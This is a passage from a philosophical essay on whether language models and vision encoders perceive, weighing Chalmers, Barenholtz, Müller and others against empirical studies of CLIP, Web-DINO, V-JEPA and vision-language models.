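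The best candidate for such a reason is the theory that all concepts are partly made up of sensory representations. That is plausible for *red* but much less so for *two*. Chalmers adds that even if the theory were true of all human concepts, it might not be true of the concepts of every possible thinker. Similarly, he thinks the evidence that thought depends on the body, on action or on the thinker's surroundings supports each claim only for some thoughts.

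McDowell could accept the example about prime numbers and still object, because his worry concerned thoughts about the world. Chalmers believes that a pure thinker could also think that something outside it causes its thoughts, and form hypotheses about what that cause is like. If it could never check these hypotheses, its thinking looks like McDowell's wheel spinning without friction. But a hypothesis can be true or false even if nobody can check it, so the objection is a stronger reason to deny that the pure thinker has knowledge than to deny that it has thoughts.

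A language model receives text, so it isn't a pure thinker. Chalmers compares it to a "pure thinker/talker", which can understand and produce language but has no other senses. Such a being could learn about Barack Obama or water from what others say, and could pick out "that person" if somebody else had just mentioned them. But it couldn't fully grasp *red*. Chalmers likens this being to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who has lived in a black and white room and knows all the physical facts about colour. She can talk expertly about red but has never seen it. Chalmers claims that language models' lack of senses doesn't show that they can't think, but he doesn't claim that they do.

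Chalmers also doubts step 1, because text might count as a sensory input. We associate senses with input from outside, conscious sensory experience, and picture-like representation. Chalmers counts anything with at least one of these features as a sense, so a text-only model has one because it takes input from outside. He chose this broad definition to be fair to his opponents, since it makes their claim that thought requires senses easier to defend. Having a sense by this definition isn't enough to show that the model perceives, because a thermostat has one too.

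### Text as a signal

Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, argues that reading may be more like seeing than it appears. Perception starts when a creature is receptive to something that carries information about its surroundings, such as light, pressure waves or chemicals in the air. Yetman argues that human-written text also carries enough information about the world to play this role, and that recent language models are receptive to it. He concludes that a model can solve the symbol grounding problem without images or sound.

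He does not conclude that the models perceive. Being receptive to a signal, as skin is to light when it burns, is only the earliest stage of perception. A creature must process the signal further to perceive the world through it.

Text also differs from light in that a sentence about Anna's cup depends on what the writer noticed, believed and wanted to say, while the light from the cup depends on the cup, whatever anyone thinks of it. If the writer is lying, a model that relies on the sentence will be wrong about the cup, but it won't have misperceived it, just as a person who believes a lie hasn't suffered an illusion. The sentence also already applies the concept of a cup. If taking something as something is the mark of perception, it was the writer who took the object to be a cup.

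A model learned most of what it has learned about cups in training, often from texts written years before. For a person, that would be more like general knowledge than perception, because we perceive things that are present now. So the only candidate for perception is what somebody types during the conversation.

However, nothing about text itself rules out perception. Chalmers notes that software can write out an image file as text, and that a powerful language model might process the result almost as well as a model built to take images. He is tentatively inclined to count this as a kind of sensing. Suppose a camera pointed at Anna's table sent the model such a file every second. If she moved the cup, the text would change whether or not anyone noticed. The model would depend on the cup much as a camera's software does, and it would be hard to say that only one of them might perceive. But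 that dependence would come from the camera, since ordinary prose doesn't change automatically when the things it describes change.

### Barenholtz: perception without a picture

In *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality* (December 2026), the computational psychologist Elan Barenholtz uses language models to argue about human perception. He thinks most scientists are mistaken in believing that the brain infers what is out there from the signals it receives and builds an inner model of the world. He asks why the brain wouldn't use those signals to guide behaviour directly if they carry enough information to reconstruct the world.

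He holds that a language model works without any inner model of the world. It produces one word, adds it to the text so far, and uses the result to produce the next. He argues that the brain likewise feeds each experience and action back in to build the next. On this view, the apparent distance of a door is a cue for how to move to get through it, not part of a picture of the room. This is close to Gibson's view that animals perceive what they can do.

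The premise about language models is doubtful. Barenholtz himself mentions research in which simple decoding programs recovered the latitude and longitude of cities from a model's internal states. Millière and Buckner report that researchers could also read the positions of the pieces in the board game Othello from the internal states of a small network trained only on lists of moves. When the researchers changed the state that stood for one square, the network chose a next move that was legal on the altered board. That is good evidence that the network used something like a map of the board. Later work suggests that the map is a patchwork of local rules rather than a single consistent model, but a patchwork can still represent the board.

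Even if language models had no such maps, brains might still have them, since a brain could produce similar behaviour differently. Barenholtz's conclusion also doesn't refute premise 1. If a door looks two steps away but takes four to reach, the cue was inaccurate. He notes that white paper indoors still looks white even when it reflects less light than coal outdoors. This is the kind of constancy Burge appeals to. Guiding action well also usually requires some accuracy.

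### What text teaches about seeing

People who have been blind from birth also learn about sight largely from what others say. *Language captures rich information about perceptibility* compares them with sighted adults and with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The people and the models judged how likely someone would be to see or hear something in scenarios described in words. The scenarios varied the object's size, its distance (right next to the observer, across the street or a block away) and whether the observer glanced or stared. Blind and sighted people gave very similar answers, and both models' answers correlated highly with theirs. GPT-4 also took size, distance and duration into account much as people did, but both models underestimated what people can perceive.

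GPT-4 has a version that takes images, so GPT-3.5 is safer evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. The result shows that language conveys a lot about the conditions for seeing. It doesn't suggest that the models see, because the blind participants gave the same answers without seeing.

Chalmers cites research by Ellie Pavlick and others in which models trained only on text arranged colours in nearly the same pattern as models that also took images. A text can convey that orange is between red and yellow, and a person who has never seen a colour can learn this by reading.

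Other features of experience seem harder to learn from text. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) reports that Xu and colleagues, in a study from the same year, asked text-only models to rate words on various features and compared the ratings with people's. The models matched people less well on sensory and motor features than on others. This is roughly what we would expect from Chalmers's account of the thinker/talker.

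Wang and colleagues suspected that models had learned more about the senses than such tests show, and that the right instruction would reveal it. They took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to DINOv2, an image model trained without any text, and the captions to Qwen3, a language model trained only on text. For each picture and its caption, they found which other items each model placed nearest to it, and counted how many the two models had in common. They did the same with 975 sound recordings, comparing Qwen3 with BEATs, a model trained only on sounds.

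Before each caption, the researchers told Qwen3 to imagine seeing what the caption described, told it to imagine hearing it, or gave no cue. Qwen3 then continued the text for 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its inner states over that continuation. With the cue to "see", the neighbours matched the image model's better and the sound model's worse. The cue to "hear" had the opposite effect. Qwen3 versions ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones matched better than the smaller ones.

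One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a dish of fried rice in an omelette. Without a cue, Qwen3 wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to "see", it described rice, egg and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other plates of food.

The cues seem to have worked through the text Qwen3 wrote. When the researchers measured its states straight after the caption, before it had written anything, the cues made the match worse. When they had the longer continuations rewritten without sensory words, the match with both the image model and the sound model dropped. Adding ten random visual words to each caption also lowered the match, so the sensory details had to suit the scene.

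Finally, Wang and colleagues tested whether the cue helped a model answer questions. A different model, which takes images, wrote captions for a set of pictures, and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about the pictures from the captions alone. Telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14 percent. The gain is small, and guessing would score about 50 percent, but the result suggests that the change in the model's states has some effect on what it can do.

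### What a shared pattern shows

These experiments give good evidence that text preserves many of the relations people notice between things by looking and listening, and that a model can recover them. But a match between two patterns doesn't by itself show that one represents the other, because, as Millière and Buckner point out, almost anything has the same structure as something else under some description. For a pattern to represent the world, the system must rely on it, and there must be a standard by which the pattern can be wrong. The Othello network meets the first condition. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have argued that training on people's rankings could meet the second, because people prefer factually correct answers.

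That would support the claim that language models represent the world, but representing the world is less than perceiving it. A history book represents the Battle of Hastings, and so does the memory of someone who has read it, but neither the book nor the reader perceives the battle. Even a perfect match between Qwen3 and an image model would support the claim that Qwen3 perceives only if the image model perceives, and it is disputed whether any image model does.

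Wang and colleagues claim less in their explanation than in the title of their study, which suggests that the right words make a language model perceive. They say the cue leads the model to continue the text as if it had visual or auditory evidence "that is never actually supplied". In a person, we would call that imagining. Someone who reads "nasi goreng Pattaya" on a menu may picture the omelette accurately because she knows what the dish usually looks like, but she hasn't seen the one in the kitchen.

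Imagining also can't tell her anything new about that dish. Suppose a caption says only "a cup on a table". If the model is told to "see" the cup, it may describe a white one with a handle, and its vectors may move closer to those that an image model produces for pictures of cups. But if the cup is red, nothing in the model will reflect this until somebody types the word "red".

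## Machine vision with and without language

Unlike Qwen3, image-recognition systems receive light through cameras, and some have learned without captions or labels. They allow a test that would be hard to run on people, nearly all of whom grow up among speakers. If a network can learn from pictures alone to tell cups from bowls, or near things from far ones, then at least this part of learning to see doesn't require words. That result wouldn't settle whether the network perceives anything, a question Sellars, McDowell, Burge and Dreyfus would answer differently.

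The most relevant part of the system here is the image encoder, which cuts a picture into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each. Researchers judge an encoder by how well a simple program or a language model can use these vectors to answer questions about the picture.

### Learning from captions

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on pictures from the web and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. A picture and a caption score higher the closer their vectors are to pointing in the same direction. Training uses a contrastive objective, which raises the score of each picture with its own caption and lowers its scores with the others.

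Suppose the training program takes three pictures with their captions, and the encoders produce these scores:

| Picture | "A red cup on a table" | "A dog on a lawn" | "A ship on a river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ship | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The program turns each row into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing by the row's total. For the cup picture, the right caption gets e² / (e² + e⁰ + e¹) = 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. The loss, which measures how wrong the encoders are, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, about 0.41. It would be zero if the probability were 1. The program does the same for the other rows, and for the columns, where it calculates the probability of the right picture for each caption. The average loss here is about 0.30, and the program adjusts both encoders slightly to reduce it. If the cup and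 the ship later score 4 with their own captions and every mismatch scores 0, the loss falls to about 0.06.

A later method, SigLIP, treats each pairing of a picture and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) gives a formula in which a function σ turns a pair's score *s* into the probability that the picture and caption belong together. The loss is −ln σ(*s*) for a true pair and −ln(1 − σ(*s*)) for a false one. For the cup picture, the cup caption adds a loss of 0.13, the dog caption 0.69 and the ship caption 1.31, so training most strongly lowers the score for the cup picture with the ship caption.

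Training an image encoder to match images with captions is a little like the training with which, according to Sellars, children begin to talk. It rewards the encoder only for what helps to tell captions apart. If hardly any caption mentions which way a cup's handle points, training does little to make the encoder record it.

### Learning from pictures alone

An encoder can also learn without any text, because the training targets can come from the pictures themselves. In one method, the program cuts two overlapping pieces from the same picture, alters their colours, and trains the encoder to give both pieces similar vectors. The encoder could do this by giving every picture the same vector, so engineers add safeguards to prevent that.

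Another method hides part of the picture and trains the network to predict it. A masked autoencoder predicts the missing pixels. Meta's DINOv2 learns both by matching views and by predicting what belongs in hidden patches. Meta's V-JEPA learns from video and predicts the vectors that an encoder would compute for the hidden part, instead of its pixels. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains the advantage with a street scene, in which a model that predicts every pixel must predict the flutter of each leaf, while a model that predicts vectors can leave out that detail and still represent the cars.

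People still influence what these networks learn. They choose the pictures, and by altering the colours of matching pieces they decide that some differences in colour shouldn't matter. But the networks never receive a word for anything in the pictures.

### Two billion pictures, with and without captions

Until recently, encoders trained with captions were much better than those trained on images alone at helping language models answer questions about pictures. Many researchers credited the captions, but the caption-trained encoders had also seen far more varied pictures. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by training CLIP encoders on two billion web images with captions, and language-free encoders, called Web-DINO, on the same images without them.

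They then connected each encoder to the same language model, Llama-3 8B, and trained the connection and the language model to answer questions about pictures. The encoder stayed fixed, so it could contribute only what it had already learned. The test combined 16 sets of questions covering general content, charts and printed text, visual details, and topics requiring background knowledge.

CLIP encoders stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters. The language-free Web-DINO encoders kept improving up to 7 billion, the largest size tested, and had the higher average score from 5 billion upwards. The largest Web-DINO encoder, trained on 8 billion examples, scored 55.2. A published CLIP-type encoder scored 54.8, and SigLIP2, trained on more than five times as many examples as Web-DINO, scored 56.3. DINOv2, an earlier language-free encoder, had scored 47.9. With sharper images, Web-DINO reached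 59.9 and SigLIP2 reached 62.0. Web-DINO was better at judging depth, with an error of 0.376 against 0.539 for SigLIP2 on images of the same size.

The most surprising result was on questions about charts and printed text. Fan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO, without captions, on only the 1.3 percent of the images that showed charts, tables or documents. It scored 40.4 on these questions, while a CLIP encoder of the same size trained on all the images and their captions scored 36.1. Web-DINO had learned what printed words look like, much as someone can learn to recognise the letters of a foreign script without knowing the language.

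That result also shows that "language-free" needs qualifying, since the pictures contained writing. The people who assembled the collection also used language to choose them, by matching their captions against a list of terms. And Web-DINO can't name what is in a picture until somebody connects it to words. Still, before anyone taught these encoders what things are called, they learned to distinguish them well enough to support answers about them. This is good evidence that learning to make such distinctions doesn't require words.

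Captions may still be useful. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), versions of SigLIP2, which was trained partly on captions, took the first six places, and the original CLIP came 25th at best. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP2's designers added language-free training, including predicting hidden parts of an image.

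### Physics from video

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA much as Baillargeon had tested babies with a screen and a box. They used pairs of videos that differed in one respect. For instance, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos, but comes out again in only one. V-JEPA predicted the vectors for the next frames, and the researchers used the term "surprise" for the distance between this prediction and the vectors its encoder then computed. They counted V-JEPA as correct on a pair if its surprise was larger for the impossible video.

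V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98 percent of the time on one set of videos, 66 percent on another and 62 percent on a third, where guessing would give 50 percent. Even a version trained on only 128 hours of video did better than chance. A system that predicted pixels, and two models that answer in text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. The comparison with the text models isn't quite fair, because their "surprise" couldn't be measured and they had to be asked which video was impossible. The reported result for each system is the best from several settings.

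V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects go on existing and keep their shape. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on tests of whether objects keep their colour, whether they are solid, or what happens when they collide. The shape and colour tests drew on Wilcox's work with babies, but the network and the babies may ignore colour for different reasons.

A more serious doubt is whether "surprise" has anything to do with objects. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, point out that an object that suddenly jumps from one place to another also breaks low-level regularities of natural video, which a network could register without representing an object. *IntPhys 2*, by Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, is a harder test with more complex scenes, on which most models scored at chance and people were nearly perfect.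 More video may not be enough to close this gap. *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data* reports that a V-JEPA model trained on recordings of what a child saw, with 0.01 percent as much data as the leading models had, performed comparably to them.

A network trained on video alone can match some of babies' expectations, though it is unclear how much this involves representing objects as solid and lasting. Adding language hasn't solved the problem either. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) found that image encoders inside vision-language models often kept the information needed to tell possible from impossible videos, but the language models receiving that information failed to use it.

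### When the answer has to be in words

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of whole models with information read directly from their encoders.

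In one task, the model sees a picture with a dot on part of an object and a second picture with four dots, labelled A to D, and has to say which of the four marks the corresponding part. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector for the first dot with its vectors for the other four and chose the most similar. They also gave the whole model a blank picture to measure how well it could guess from the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with DINOv2 as the encoder.

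| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 25 |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 50 |
| Match the style of a painting | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 50 |

On both matching tasks, the whole model did worse with the picture than without it. Models with caption-trained encoders also fell far short of what their encoders allowed. The researchers could still read the information from the vectors inside the language model, so it hadn't been lost on the way. Training the language model further helped more than training the encoder or projector by the same amount. Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model was the main obstacle. The models are small by current standards, and the comparison for the question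 about distance is less direct because the researchers had to train an extra network to read depth from the encoder.

To find the reason, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested matching separately on parts that have familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and parts that don't, such as the place where the handlebars meet the stem. When the model Qwen3VL-8B reasoned step by step, it got 65.3 percent right for named parts and 47.9 percent for nameless ones. Reading its vectors directly gave 68.6 and 61.6 percent, so lacking a name lowered accuracy much more in the written answers. The gap between written answers and vectors was wider for random squiggles. A smaller version of the model chose the matching squiggle 29.0 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, while reading its vectors gave 74.2 percent.

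The researchers then taught the smaller model made-up names for the squiggles. It got 86.0 percent right when the names were ordinary words such as "cup" and "anchor", and 62.8 percent even when they were meaningless strings of characters. From these results, the model seems able to use what it has registered only if it has a word for it, as a believer in all three premises might expect. But it can also learn to compare shapes without names. In another experiment, the researchers trained it directly on matching squiggles, without naming them. It then matched 98.7 percent of squiggles it had never seen, and did well on small mazes too. Shahgir and colleagues blame the usual training, which rewards models for turning pictures into text.

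The nonconceptualist might compare the model with Anna, who has no name for red27, but Anna can find the matching chip on a chart, and the model failed at that kind of matching. The information in its vectors seems closer to an early stage of processing in Anna's brain, like the zero-crossings she never notices, than to how something looks to her.

A vision-language model can answer in words without losing what its encoder recorded. *DepthLM* taught vision-language models to estimate distances using only text answers as training, and the trained models were more than twice as accurate as most leading vision-language models. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that a language model can make up for weak visual vectors by using their context. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) improved several models' answers without further training by making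 the relevant region of the picture stand out.

### The best models in 2026

A model may score well without relying on the picture. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) degraded or covered parts of pictures and found that models' answers changed less than their accuracy would suggest. A model may also have good visual skills without understanding the scene. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues tested models on physics, causes and what other people want. Some models handled the pictures well but did worse than people in all three areas.

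The newest models make far fewer mistakes, but most of the mistakes that remain are visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Across all 18 models, visual perception errors caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting (23 percent).

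Extra reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less with pictures than with calculation. Kelly and colleagues measured how often the model correctly answered all 16 tries at closely related questions. More reasoning raised that score from 55.1 to 97.5 percent for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent for vision. We would expect this if the reasoning works on a description that already lacks the relevant detail, but also if the encoder missed the detail in the first place. The study doesn't distinguish these explanations.

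The 73 percent figure also needs care because the researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, and more than half of the questions had images. Individual people working without tools got 90.8 percent of the original questions right. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics, while the models did the reverse.

Other tests point to similar weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 16 percent of the items in all three attempts, and 61.8 percent of the counting items. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53 percent of 8,573 failures to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. These results show that vision-language models are still unreliable at some simple visual tasks. They don't show that the models perceive nothing, since a person who miscounts objects can still see them.

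### Müller: what must be there before learning

The language-free encoders learned without words, but they might have needed some other capacity before they could learn. In *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, the philosopher Müller (2005) argues that learning to see requires processing that the learner's concepts can't influence. He extends Harnad's symbol grounding problem to vision. A camera turns light into a sequence of electrical charges. To see a cup, a system connected to the camera must somehow treat these charges as coming from things outside it, and it can't learn to do this from more charges.

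Müller draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined sitting in a room and following English instructions for handling Chinese symbols he doesn't understand. Connecting a camera to the room wouldn't help him understand them, because its signals would be "just more Chinese" to him. Müller also compares a newborn's brain to astronomers who pick up a television signal from another planet. They could decode it only if they already knew that it carried a sequence of images, and something about what those images were like.

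Babies learn to see, so Müller concludes that they must be born with a system that organises its output spatially, into edges and areas, and separates one object from another. The system follows rules, such as that neighbouring elements belong together and that contours continue smoothly. These rules come before any concepts the baby acquires, and the baby needs their results to acquire concepts. The output can also be wrong, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, so it has content. Müller concludes that this content is nonconceptual and, at least at first, unaffected by what the person believes.

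The argument gives good reason to think that perceivers need some structure before they learn, but its last steps are weaker. Innate structure doesn't depend on concepts that the child has learned, but a conceptualist can again appeal to innate concepts. Innateness also doesn't imply that the system stays closed off later, and Müller accepts that this is a question for experiments.

V-JEPA and Web-DINO seem to be counterexamples, because they start with random numbers and nobody programs them with rules about edges or objects. Garrido and colleagues take V-JEPA's success to show that such knowledge needn't be built in. Müller could reply that the networks start with part of the structure he says a learner needs, because their input already arrives as patches with places in a picture and, in V-JEPA's case, times as well. He could add that a network that predicts its own inputs well may still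 treat them as mere signals, without representing anything outside as their cause.

The second reply is hard to test, and it applies to newborns as much as to networks. The first is better, but it shows only that a learner needs a spatial format, not that it needs Müller's rules for picking out objects. Image encoders do illustrate the kind of closed-off system he has in mind. The ones that Fan and Fu and their colleagues tested stayed fixed while the language model was trained, so nothing the model learned could change the vectors it received.

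### One camera, four criteria

Suppose the camera on the wall of Anna's kitchen uses a language-free encoder, and engineers have trained a simple program to sort the encoder's vectors into numbered categories. When Anna puts down her cup, the system outputs "41". Whether it perceives the cup is a separate question from whether it is conscious, and the verdicts below address only the first. Müller also distinguishes perception from experience, and thinks that people with blindsight perceive things without experiencing them.

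The classifier fails Sellars's 1956 standard because its output, "41", isn't a claim that it could defend or withdraw. Adding a language model would let it say, "It's a cup, because it has a handle." But a reason counts only if it bears on the answer. When Qwen3VL-8B explained its choices among unfamiliar squiggles, its accuracy fell from 57.1 to 37.7 percent, and Shahgir and colleagues found it was inventing descriptions. Sellars's later standard is easier, and bees meet it, but it requires mapping one's surroundings and finding one's way about in them, which a camera fixed to a wall doesn't do.

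McDowell would also say no, but because of how concepts enter the system. With a language-free encoder, the system processes the image first and applies words afterwards, and McDowell denies that human experience works in that order. A caption-trained encoder looks closer to his view, since words have shaped how it processes images from the start. But training did this by raising and lowering scores for matches between images and captions. McDowell requires that the abilities used in perception also be used in judgements that the perceiver can defend and revise, and neither the encoder nor the category program makes such judgements.

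Burge requires constancies, not reasons or words, and the evidence that vision models meet this standard is mixed. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani et al., 2024) found that DINOv2's vectors carry information about depth and the slant of surfaces, which would help the system keep track of the cup's real size and shape, while CLIP's did so very poorly. But most models matched objects and scenes well after small changes of viewpoint and very badly after large ones. The system also may not use all the information that a researcher can extract from its vectors. If the category program ignores depth, being able to read depth from the vectors doesn't show that the system represents the cup as being a certain distance away.

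Dreyfus's standard is whether the cup matters to the system in a situation where it acts. The camera never reaches for anything, so the cup can't draw it to act as the doorknob draws a hand. In the position paper *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, Sminchisescu (2026) separates systems that take their input as given from systems that choose what to look at, and warns against confusing a verbal description with perception. The distinction matters in practice. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on tasks that involve scanning a picture or working through it in steps. The best model solved 10.6 percent of the tasks, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. A robot that looked again from another angle before grasping the cup would come closer to Dreyfus's standard, but he would still ask whether it had any stake in getting the cup.

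Engineers could change some of these verdicts without affecting the others. Better training on video might give the system perceptual constancies and so satisfy Burge, but it would not make the system any more able to give reasons. Adding a language model might let it give reasons without improving its constancies. Putting the camera on a robot would bring the system closer to Dreyfus's standard, even without language. Sellars, McDowell and Dreyfus could agree with Burge on every fact about the current system and still disagree with him about whether it perceives the cup. Only Burge's verdict depends on something that further experiments on the system could settle.
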